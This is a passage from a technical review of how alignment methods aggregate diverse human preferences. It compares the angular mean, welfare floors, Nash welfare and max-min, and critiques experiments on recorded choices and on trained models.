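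Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of types and features, the angular mean lies within (1 − α) × 180° of a type with share α, so its agreement with that type is at least α. Mathematicians had previously proved this bound on the angle only for vectors in a plane.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some type lies at an angle D from the angular mean, and D is over the limit. Start at the mean and move directly away from that type's vector along a great circle, over the far side of the sphere and back towards the type from behind. Because a sphere curves, this leaves every other type no further away than the same move would on a flat surface, which limits how much their squared angles can grow. Part of that limit depends on whether the move sets off towards each type or away from it. Those parts, including the one for the neglected type, must cancel, because the starting point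 was already the best in its neighbourhood. For a move of α × 360°, the remaining terms show that the total being minimised changes by at most

4πα × ((1 − α)π − D),

with angles in radians. This is negative whenever D is over the limit, so the new point is better than the angular mean, which is impossible.

There is no formula for the angular mean, and a computer search for it can get stuck, although starting from the arithmetic mean usually works. If the search ends 9° away from the angular mean, no type loses more than five percentage points of agreement.

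The angular mean in the example puts a weight of 0.37 on length and 0.93 on politeness. The two groups disagree about length, but this rule ranks answers mainly on politeness, which the majority doesn't care about at all and the minority cares about only a little. Much of each group's agreement with the ranking is on pairs where it has little at stake.

The guarantee also depends on the answers being evenly spread in every direction. If nearly all the pairs differ only in length, the angular mean still favours the longer answer, so the majority wins nearly all of them. Baharav and colleagues consider even spread natural in many settings, but their example of items described by their percentiles on independent features doesn't quite work, because such items fill a cube, which isn't the same in every direction. Independent features with the same normal distribution would qualify. A language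 model's sampled answers probably wouldn't, since they tend to differ much more in some ways than in others. The rule did stay proportional, however, on the uneven mixes that Baharav and colleagues tried.

### Proportionality within a single batch

A long-run guarantee allows a group to lose every decision in one batch, provided it does better in others. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any batch of three or more items, there are populations for which every linear rule with fixed weights will, on average, give some group less than the guaranteed share within the batch.

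Suppose a batch consists of five answers that differ only in length, and 60% of people prefer longer answers while 40% prefer shorter ones. Fixed weights rank the five from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, so the ranking matches one group's preferences on all ten pairs and the other's on none. The order longest, shortest, second longest, second shortest, middle would match the majority on six pairs and the minority on four, exactly in proportion to their sizes, but no fixed weight on length produces that order.

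A rule that is applied separately to each batch can do better. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Lederer introduced in 2025, repeatedly picks the Borda winner, then reduces the weight of the people who contributed to its score. It gives each type its share of the pairs in every batch, rounded down to a whole number. But a pair's order now depends on the rest of the batch, so the developer can no longer publish one set of weights that decides every case.

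The gap between the long-run and per-batch guarantees shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, because a large batch is unlikely to vary in only one way. But a language model usually shows its user only the top-ranked answer, so the user does not benefit from agreement further down the ranking.

### Welfare floors

Individual proportionality counts pairs and ignores how much they matter to anyone. A welfare floor limits how badly off a person can be. Wojtowicz and colleagues write the designer's problem as

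maximise the sum of wₙ × Uₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n,

where Uₙ is person n's benefit compared with a model that chooses at random, wₙ is their weight in the total, and bₙ is their floor. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted total with no floors, in which person n's weight is wₙ + ηₙ. The addition ηₙ is never negative, and it is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. In effect, a floor raises the weight of the people who would otherwise fall below it until they no longer do.

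In the 170° example, suppose a group's benefit is 1 from a model built for it alone and 0 from a coin toss. If answers are evenly spread and the model always picks the higher-scoring of two answers, a group's benefit is the cosine of its angle to the collective vector. Under the arithmetic mean, the minority's benefit is −0.88. To raise that to zero, the designer has to increase the minority's weight from 0.40 to 0.59, almost equal to the majority's 0.60.

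| Rule | Agreement: majority, minority | Benefit: majority, minority | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90%, 16% | 0.95, −0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angular mean | 62%, 43% | 0.37, −0.21 | 0.14 |
| Floor at coin-toss level | 56%, 50% | 0.17, 0 | 0.10 |
| Nash welfare | 53%, 52% | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Max-min | 53%, 53% | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last row, max-min, is a special case of a floor. It makes the worst-off person as well off as possible by raising a common floor to the highest level that everyone can reach at once. If several models reach that level, Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the one with the highest total. Only the angular mean gives both groups their share of the pairs. The rules below it in the table leave the 60% group with less than 60%, because a floor protects people regardless of how many there are.

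A floor can also guarantee each person at least what a random dictatorship would have given them, and the same method works for groups. When the floors rise in equal steps, each step lowers the total by at least as much as the one before. In the example, raising the minority's benefit from −0.88 to −0.21 lowers the average by 0.11 for each point the minority gains, and raising it from −0.21 to zero lowers the average by 0.18 per point.

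Floors also reward people for overstating their disagreement. If the minority's real vector is 170° from the majority's but it reports one 175° away, the floor applies to the reported vector. The collective vector then moves from 80° to 85° away from the majority's, and the minority's real benefit rises from 0 to 0.09.

### Whether a few people should have that much influence

If 999 people share one vector and one person holds its exact opposite, a floor at coin-toss level for everybody reduces the benefit of all thousand people to zero, since anything the 999 gain is that person's loss. Under the angular mean, the same person would be entitled to one pair in a thousand. The problem also arises with real preferences. On data about language model answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues trace the losses from their floors to a small number of people whose floors were binding, and find that including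 these people makes everyone else worse off.

Defenders of floors reply that any training method distributes harm. Ordinary RLHF also sets how much each person's preferences count, through who happens to be in the annotator pool, and it harms some people without anyone having decided that it should. Floors, they argue, make those choices visible so people can contest them. This is a fair defence of writing the choices down, but it doesn't explain why one person should be able to cancel the gains of 999.

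The designer could weaken the floor. If the floor lets a person lose up to half of the most they could have gained, the 999 can keep half of their possible benefit. The floor could instead protect only groups above a certain size. This would remove the lone objector's veto, but it would also leave anybody whose situation is rare unprotected. Either way, somebody has to set the limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that this concentrates power in whoever sets it, and they leave open who that should be.

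### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a benefit of 2 with one that gives 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but they note that Nash welfare favors the first answer, which has broader appeal. For two people, the products are 4 and 3. Max-min also selects the first answer, because its worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1.

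The rules start to disagree if the second answer becomes more attractive to its supporters. If they get 3.5, the second answer has the higher total, but its product (3.5) is still below the first answer's 4. If they get 4.2, Nash welfare also favors the second answer. Max-min favors the first answer however much the supporters gain.

Because Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits, nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. If one person reports everything on a scale twice as large, both products double and their order stays the same. The arithmetic mean and max-min both lack this property. But Nash welfare depends on where zero is. Suppose the supporters get 4.2, and we measure all benefits from a starting point half a point higher. The products become 2.25 for the first answer and 1.85 for the second, so the first answer wins again. The method also requires everybody's benefit to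 be above zero, which is hard to satisfy when groups are far apart. In the 170° example, only collective vectors in a band 10° wide satisfy it.

### What developers must record

Most preference datasets don't record who made each comparison, so a developer often has, in effect, a single anonymous comparison from each person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that this can be enough for averaging. Each person compares one pair of answers whose difference points in a random direction. The developer subtracts the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one, scales all these differences to the same length, and averages them over everybody. For any one person, the differences they favour fill the half of the space on their vector's side, so by symmetry the average of those differences points along their vector. The average over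 the whole population is therefore proportional to the arithmetic mean of people's vectors.

Ge and colleagues' result is compatible with Halpern and colleagues' finding that comparisons can't in general identify the answer with the highest total benefit. Two populations can split in the same way over two answers and still care to different degrees. The results don't conflict because Ge and colleagues assume that every vector has the same length, which rules out one person caring more than another overall, and that developers can ask about differences in every direction.

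Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person doesn't reveal inequality. Consider a hypothetical population in which half the people want long answers and half want short ones, and another in which half want polite answers and half want blunt ones. Every possible comparison splits both populations evenly, but a model that favours long answers pleases half of the first population and disappoints the other half, while leaving everyone in the second indifferent. A rule that depends on the spread of benefits therefore can't distinguish the two populations from this data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for the broad class of estimators that fit a model by minimising an average loss. Without information about annotators, none of them can reliably estimate how much people's preferences between two answers vary, however much data it has.

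Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish the two populations. If each person judges two pairs in which the first answer is much longer and the difference in politeness is random, their two choices always match in the population divided over length, but only half the time in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of vectors in the population, not just its average and spread. One comparison per person also works if people say whether their preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". Halpern and colleagues mention other possible sources of the same information, such as asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to choose.

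The conditions are demanding because people's preferences must be weighted sums of known features, and the developer must be able to produce pairs of answers that differ in any chosen direction, which is hard to do with text. The theorem for two comparisons also assumes unlimited participants, and the number needed in practice grows with the number of features. Ge and colleagues describe such results as a theoretical ceiling.

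Linking two answers to one person takes only a random identifier, so it needn't reveal who anyone is. Developers who keep identifiers can also use them in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary reward fitting can produce any weighted average of people's vectors, including the one a floor requires, if each person's labels are reweighted separately for each question. If the labels are pooled and everyone counts equally, at most one set of weights can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, whichever questions the developers ask.

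The angular mean and Nash welfare depend only on the distribution of vectors, so in principle two comparisons per person are enough. A floor for a named group also requires knowing who belongs to the group. Max-min is harder to apply because it depends on the worst-off person in the whole population. If one person in 100,000 has very unusual preferences, a sample of 10,000 people will include no such person about nine times out of ten, and max-min will then protect only the people sampled.

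## Experiments that apply rival rules to recorded human choices

The theorems mostly describe worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. To find out how much the rule matters in practice, researchers fit a preference model to each person's recorded choices. They then apply several rules to the fitted models and measure how often each rule's result agrees with each person, or how much each person benefits from it. These experiments do not involve training a language model.

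The method comes from systems meant to make real decisions. In the first version of *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a proposal for self-driving cars, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted models to 1,303,778 people using 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each. In 2019 Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on donated food. It modelled the charity's stakeholders and used the Borda rule to combine the models' rankings of possible recipients for each donation.

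### Four sets of recorded choices

The Moral Machine dataset is the largest, with 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *AllotNet* (2026). In the kidney surveys, respondents choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as life expectancy, dependents and criminal record. The 412 Food Rescue data record which of two organisations people would send a donation to.

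Only the fourth set, Community Alignment, concerns language models. It holds over 200,000 comparisons of model answers by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the set, whose annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. Their disagreements therefore mostly reflect their views, not mistakes in applying a developer's guidelines.

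Two teams have compared rules on these data. Both describe each option by a list of features and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight a person gives to each feature. But they don't always count the same thing as a person:

| Data | Baharav and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 countries, 24 features | Individuals, 20 features |
| Kidney allocation | 404 people, 8 features | People in an earlier survey, 5 features |
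| Food donation | 19 stakeholders, 7 features | 19 stakeholders, 7 features |
| Community Alignment | Not used | 2,387 annotators, 15 features |

### Five rules that barely differ

Baharav and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean, the angular mean, the geometric median, the Borda rule and Proportional Sequential Borda. The geometric median picks the weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights. It doesn't square the distances as the arithmetic mean does, so people with unusual weights affect it less. The two Borda rules rank each batch of options separately, while the other three use one fixed set of weights for every batch.

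For each dataset, the team drew 2,000 batches of ten random items and counted the pairs on which each rule's ranking agreed with each voter. As in their theorem, a rule's score is the worst-off voter's agreement divided by that voter's entitlement. Voters have equal weight, so each of the 404 kidney respondents is entitled to agreement on 1/404 of the pairs.

On the original data, all five rules scored about 11 for food donation, 111 for the Moral Machine and between 132 and 135 for kidneys. The scores are high because the entitlements are tiny. They correspond to agreement with the collective ranking on about 58% of pairs for the worst-off food-donation stakeholder, 81% for the worst-off country in the Moral Machine, and 33% for the worst-off kidney respondent. All five rules therefore gave the worst-off kidney respondent more than a hundred times their entitlement, but still served that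 person worse than a random ranking, which would agree with them on half the pairs on average.

The rules give similar results because the voters' weights point in similar directions. The average angle between two voters' weights was 21° for the Moral Machine, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food donation. The three rules with fixed weights were within about 6° of one another on every dataset. Baharav and colleagues also simulated two types of voter and found that the choice of rule had little effect until the types were more than 90° apart.

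### Raising the disagreement

For a harder test, the team kept only two features from each dataset, choosing the pair on which voters' directions varied most. For kidneys these were past alcoholism and criminal record, and for the Moral Machine they were the numbers of large women and male executives among those at risk. The average angle rose to about 80°, and some voters now wanted exactly opposite things. A score below 1 in this table means that the worst-off voter got less than their entitlement:

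| Rule | Food donation | Kidney allocation | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

The arithmetic mean gave the worst-off voter less than half of their entitlement on two of the three datasets. The angular mean was the only fixed-weight rule that gave the worst-off voter more than their entitlement on all three, as its theorem suggests. Ordinary Borda also did this, and it gave the worst-off voter more than the angular mean did on two datasets.

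The angular mean's success is modest in absolute terms. Its score of 3.3 on the kidney data means that the worst-off person agrees with the collective on only 0.8% of pairs. With two features and people's weights pointing in nearly every direction, any fixed set of weights will be nearly opposite to somebody's. Proportional Sequential Borda can order each batch differently, so it agreed with its worst-off kidney respondent on about 19% of pairs, still well below what a random ranking would give.

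In a further stress test, the angular mean helped groups more than isolated individuals. The test used random samples of voters from the two-feature data, keeping only samples in which the angles between voters varied widely, which selects for a few tight clusters that are far apart. As the samples grew, the scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters. Each voter's entitlement shrinks in the same proportion, so the worst-off voter's share of pairs stayed about the same. The other three rules, including ordinary Borda, scored near 1 and often below it, which means the worst-off voter's share shrinks towards zero as more people join. The difference probably arises because people who want nearly the same thing share in the protection due to their whole cluster.

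The arithmetic mean's failures were less consistent than the table suggests. When Baharav and colleagues gave voters random weights instead of equal ones, the order of the rules changed in the two-feature Moral Machine data, with the arithmetic mean at 2.4 and the angular mean at 1.5, although they reported that it did not. In two smaller kidney surveys, with 17 and 43 people, every rule gave the worst-off person at least 2.8 times their entitlement, even after the researchers cut the data to two features.

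The two-feature versions also exaggerate how much voters disagree overall. In the full Moral Machine data, countries are only 21° apart on average, so the two features they disagree on most can account for only a small part of their preferences. Keeping only those features removes nearly everything the countries agree on. The results therefore show how the rules behave when disagreement is severe, but not how often such disagreement occurs.

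### People who do worse than chance

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured benefit instead of agreement on pairs, and counted a random choice between the two options as zero. They compared a rule that always picks the option with the higher total benefit, RLHF on pooled comparisons, a random dictatorship, and welfare floors.

Without floors, some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators had negative benefits under every rule, including random dictatorship, because an equal chance of being the dictator does not protect people with unusual views. Someone who disagrees with 80% of the others on a typical question will get their way only about 20% of the time, compared with half the time under a coin toss.

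Floors removed the harm by keeping every annotator at or above the chosen minimum, but they lowered average benefit, which fell further as the minimum rose towards the coin-toss level. Another test used a personal floor, under which nobody could lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. Again, a few people whose floors were binding accounted for almost all the effects that annotators had on one another's benefits.

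The random dictatorship had a cost of its own, which differed a good deal between datasets. It lost more total benefit where majorities were narrower:

| Data | Benefit lost, compared with the highest possible total | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

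The losses in all four datasets were well below the almost total loss that is possible in theory. The lottery also spread benefits more evenly than the total-benefit rule or pooled RLHF when the team assumed that people choose with little random error. A developer who cares mainly about even treatment might accept a loss of 16%, but a loss of 42% is harder to justify.

It is less clear which annotators were harmed. The fitted models predicted 74.5% of held-out Community Alignment choices. The team also split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how annotators affected one another's benefits. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Annotators averaged about 57 comparisons each, so some probably look like outliers by chance. A floor would then give these people extra weight because the model had misjudged them.

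### How much Moral Machine participants disagree

The two teams seem to contradict each other about the Moral Machine. Baharav and colleagues found that its voters were more alike than those in their other two main datasets. Wojtowicz and colleagues found high disagreement, with many people giving features positive weights and many others giving them negative weights.

Much of the difference comes from who counts as a voter. Baharav and colleagues pooled all the responses from each country and fitted one set of weights to them, leaving out countries with fewer than 1,000 responses. Pooling hides disagreement within a country. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 55% in another would spare pedestrians over passengers, and the rest would do the reverse. The fitted weights for both countries favour pedestrians, so the countries appear to agree, even though a large minority in each would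 spare the passengers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, which has the opposite problem. They had about 69 comparisons per person from which to estimate 20 weights. The fitted models predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices. Their average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting fifty-fifty. When the team repeated the split-half test on these data, the correlation was only 0.08. With estimates this noisy, two people who hold the same views can easily end up with weights of opposite sign.

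The country averages probably make Moral Machine participants look more alike than they are, and the individual fits probably make them look more divided. Neither analysis can therefore establish how much a given rule would override individuals in that study. Much of the 41.8% loss under random dictatorship may be due to noise.

The kidney results seem to conflict in the other direction. Baharav and colleagues found larger angles in the kidney data than in the Moral Machine data, while Wojtowicz and colleagues found that kidney respondents mostly agree on the direction in which each feature should count but differ on its weight. The surveys differ, but both findings could hold for the same people, because angles reflect differences in both direction and weight. If everyone agreed on the direction of every feature and gave the features random weights, two people would typically be about 50°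 apart, not far below the 57° that Baharav and colleagues measured.

### What the fitted models leave out

All these results represent people by fitted weights, and a weighted sum of features may be a poor description of how people decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding a squared term for each feature, so that, for example, a patient's tenth year on the waiting list can count for less than the first. The kidney data was the only dataset where this improved both accuracy and log loss, with accuracy rising from 87.8% to 89.1%. There isn't much room for improvement there, because respondents who saw the same question again gave a different answer 6.9% of the time.

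On the other datasets, the richer models had higher log loss, generally because there were too few comparisons per person to fit them. Acting on the simpler models when the richer ones were true would have reduced total benefit by at most 4% on any dataset. The form of the model therefore seems to matter less here than the shortage of data on each person.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models meant to reflect how people reach a decision. On kidney choices, these models were at least as accurate as logistic models and decision trees. Neither comparison of aggregation rules used such models.

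The choice of features is a bigger worry for language model answers than for patients. A kidney survey shows respondents the same few facts that the fitted model uses, but a prose answer has no fixed list of facts. Wojtowicz and colleagues converted the answers into numbers with a text-embedding model and reduced them to 15 features, without claiming that 15 are enough. If people cared about something the features leave out, the measured benefits would not reflect it.

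The options were also often artificial. In their main tests, Baharav and colleagues drew options evenly from every direction, though real patients and charities differ more in some directions than in others. Three of the four datasets concern choices about cars, kidneys and food, so the evidence on how rules treat judgments of a model's answers comes mainly from one dataset.

### Answers that a minority finds unacceptable

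For language model answers, a third experiment uses people's rankings directly instead of fitted models. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which answers a collective should permit, instead of which one is best. Their main data on AI answers come from CoVal, a dataset in which annotators rank four AI-generated answers to an ethical prompt and can flag any as unacceptable. The experiment used 319 prompts for which at least one annotator flagged an answer.

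The simplest rule permits every answer that at least half the annotators find acceptable. Another gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an answer if all its members flag it and prefer enough of the other answers to it, and smaller groups must prefer more of them. With four answers, a minority can block one only if it makes up more than a quarter of the annotators and all its members rank that answer last.

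On 50 of the 319 prompts, majority approval permitted an answer that such a minority could block. The team also built 60 simulated votes from kidney data and 60 from Moral Machine data, with random options. The kidney voters were 301 people who had reported how much weight they gave each feature, while the Moral Machine voters were again 137 countries with fitted weights. Majority approval permitted such an answer in 37 of the kidney votes and in none of the Moral Machine votes.

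The veto rule had the reverse problem. On 52 prompts, it permitted an answer that fewer than half the annotators found acceptable, because the objectors were too few or ranked the answers too differently to block it. The team's compromise measures a group's blocking power relative to the number of people who accept the answer, rather than to everyone. A small minority then has roughly its proportional veto, and any majority can block an answer that all its members flag. The compromise avoided both problems on every dataset, as its definition guarantees.

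On 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one of the four answers had no flags, so a developer who needed only one answer could have chosen an unflagged one without overriding anyone's objection. But the number of annotators varied between prompts, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who objects.

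## Experiments that train models under different rules

The experiments on recorded choices stop once a rule has produced a ranking. Training a model adds two more steps where people's judgments can be lost. A reward model has to learn preferences from limited data, and a language model then has to learn from the reward model. Most researchers who train models under different rules use small models and simulated people. They know exactly what each simulated person prefers, but they also decide how much those people disagree.

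### The colour example in a trained model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained models on their own example of five people and three colours. They started from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and used a single prompt asking for a favourite colour. They created 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and one simulated person at random and recording which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method related to Nash learning that is meant to produce the maximal lottery.

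| Simulated people | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five, choosing only between red and blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | One colour every time (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

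The theorems predict these outcomes. With two colours the rule made no difference, and it mattered only when a third colour separated the Borda winner from the majority's favourite or created a cycle. Neither method gave the two people who favour red a steady share. Under RLHF they always got red when green was available and never got it otherwise.

The test was easy for both methods. It used 2,048 comparisons, almost 700 for each pair of colours, whereas real preference datasets often have only one for each pair of answers. The experiment shows that training can reach the predicted outcomes when data are plentiful and the answers are single words.

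### Training for proportions

Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on a somewhat larger problem. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to the smallest share of people who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison with another answer. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ten questions about favourite colours with ten possible answers, using 10,000 comparisons from a thousand simulated people.

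The win rate is how often people prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. For each colour, the proportionality score divides how often the model gives that colour by the share of people who rank it first, then takes the lowest result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the comparison method, had a win rate of 85.7% and a proportionality score of zero, so at least one colour that some people ranked first almost never appeared in the model's answers. The proportional method had a win rate of 61.6% and a proportionality score of 0.088.

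A score of 0.088 is still low, because it means the model gave some colour less than a tenth as often as its support warranted. Under the rule itself, the worst shares of any two answers add up to at most 1, so ten of them add up to at most 5, and every colour should get at least a fifth of its share. The trained model fell more than half short of that guarantee. One likely reason is that 10,000 comparisons spread over ten questions and 45 pairs of colours leave only about 22 for each pair on each question, too few to estimate the shares well.

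The choice of method mattered much less on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 general prompts. GPT-4.1 made one comparison per prompt on behalf of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. For expertise, the proportional method had a win rate of 76.1% and a proportionality score of 0.143, compared with 77.0% and 0.132 for DPO. For style, the proportional method raised the proportionality score from 0.379 to 0.501 and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. Kim and colleagues attribute the less clear trade-off to noise, because GPT-4.1 also had to classify which group each of the trained model's answers suited.

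Their only test on real people's preferences used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and no language model, with 100,000 comparisons sampled in each run. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% against a random choice of film and a proportionality score of zero, while the proportional method had 59.9% and 0.49. The researchers also let one group at a time misreport its rankings. On average, this raised the chance that the group's favourite was chosen by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under a slightly sharpened version of the proportional method.

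### A separate reward model for each group

Developers can fit several reward models instead of a single one for everyone. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers (20 to 35 words), another detailed answers (60 to 90 words), and the third technical answers (40 to 60 words). Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. They made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the researchers held out a quarter of the raters for testing.

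Their preference-aware method sorts the comparisons into three clusters, without using the group labels, and fits a reward model to each. The reward models are simple logistic regressions, and the researchers did not train a language model. The pooled reward model agreed with 46.9% of the test comparisons, and the separate models agreed with 67.9%. The gap in agreement between the highest and lowest groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Agreement rose by 7.3 points for the group that the pooled model agreed with most, and by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the other two.

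The pooled result is odd because guessing would be right half the time. The test split may explain it. Each group has exactly 20 raters, so a group that is overrepresented among the training raters is underrepresented among the test raters. A pooled model that learns the most common taste in training is then tested on fewer people who share it. The groups are equal in size, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe the pooled model as favouring a majority over two minorities.

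The test set was also small, with about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group. Chance alone could move a group's accuracy by five or six points, so the narrower gap may not be real, but the overall gain of 21 points is too large to dismiss as chance. Separate models seem to help when groups want opposite things, although the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

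### Max-min training when the minority is small

Developers who fit separate reward models still have to decide how to train one language model for everybody. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) introduced a method based on the max-min rule. Developers fit a reward model to each group, then train the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. The paper also gives an impossibility result for single reward models when preferences are diverse. Its experiments use GPT-2, a small older model, with positive sentiment and conciseness as the competing preferences. They also use the larger Tulu2-7B.

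The method protects a group only as well as it estimates the group's preferences, and a small group supplies few comparisons to estimate them from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

Their alternative keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models learn. All the groups share one layer that learns common traits from everyone's comparisons, and each group has a small part of its own that learns how much each trait matters to it. They tested this on single-turn dialogue and on two other tasks, both with simulated groups:

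- **Film reviews.** GPT-2 continues the opening words of a review. The majority wants short text, and the minority cares 70% about positive sentiment and 30% about brevity.
- **School mathematics.** Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves word problems. Both groups put a 20% weight on correct answers. The majority puts the other 80% on brevity, and the minority puts it on step-by-step explanation.

The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better. The last row gives the score for max-min training with the groups' true preferences instead of learned ones.

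| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: separate models | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

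The shared layer helped most when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, probably because the minority then had enough comparisons to train its own model, and sharing a layer with people who wanted the opposite made the results worse. The exact crossover is uncertain because separate models did worse at 5% than at 1%, which more data should not cause. Results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

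Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, a bound under which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That seems too strong, because other people's comparisons can reveal the common traits but can't show how a group that supplies no comparisons weighs them.

The rule would have its usual drawbacks even with a perfect reward model. The scores cover only the minority, so they do not measure how much the majority gave up, and the comparison does not include ordinary pooled training.

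### Five ways to combine the same human ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with real people, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five model responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

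One study combined toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to fine-tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

| How they combined the ratings | Ratings left for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 24.2 points |
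| Average, rounded to the nearest grade | 1,761 | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | At most 1,761 | 15.8 points |
| The first person's rating | 1,761 | 14.6 points |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | About 260 | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. The table only partly supports this, because the amount of data changes along with the rule. If the order of raters is arbitrary, keeping only the first person's rating gives the same mix of opinions as keeping them all, with a third of the data. The 9.6-point difference between those two rows therefore reflects the amount of data rather than whose opinions were kept. The tiny effect of training on unanimous cases is probably also due to the amount of data.

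Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave one rating per response. Averaging did better by about seven points. If three people rate a response 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3 but no grade has a majority. One person's strong objection also shifts the average but is lost in a majority vote. In a related experiment, reducing the scale from five grades to two cut the improvement from 24.2 to 19.8 points, which again suggests that strength of feeling matters.

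These results measure how toxic GPT-4o-mini judges the models to be, not whether the models preserve people's judgments. A rule could do well on this measure while overriding the raters who saw nothing wrong with the original responses.

### Voting rules that hardly differ on two answers

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge pairs of answers on several criteria. They combined the judgments by majority vote, Borda, Condorcet or Copeland, and trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B with DPO on each set of labels. On 200 test pairs where the four annotators largely agreed, the models trained on majority-vote and Borda labels each picked the preferred answer 78.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for Condorcet and 81.5% for Copeland.

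The best and worst of these differ by six test pairs, which is small enough to be due to chance. There is also little reason to expect a difference, because with only two answers to choose from, all four rules pick the one more voters prefer. Any gap must come from ties, from how the rules count votes on separate criteria, or from noise in training.

Their own rule converts each judgment into a strength between 0 and 1 and combines the strengths. With the same DPO training, it reached 85.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 90% when they replaced ordinary DPO with a version that trains harder on pairs with clearer results. On pairs where annotators disagreed, the preferences predicted with their rule and ordinary DPO averaged about 13 points from an even split, compared with 18 under majority voting. Closeness to an even split is a crude standard, however, because a pair that divides people three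 to one should get a 75% prediction.

The method's formula gives a lone dissenter little weight, although Pan and colleagues describe it as balancing majority signals with minority perspectives. It orders annotators by how closely they match the consensus and gives most weight to those in the middle. With four annotators and the published settings, the middle two each get about 42% of the weight, and the most dissenting one gets about 7%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

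The researchers also measured how varied the models' answers were on prompts where human annotators disagreed. In the original model's answers, 29% of two-word sequences were distinct. The figure fell to 23% after DPO on majority labels and to 0.7% after SimPO, a variant that drops the penalty for drifting from the original model. Their own method raised it to 44%. The SimPO result is a clear case of preference collapse on the questions where a range of answers is most appropriate.

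### Simulated juries

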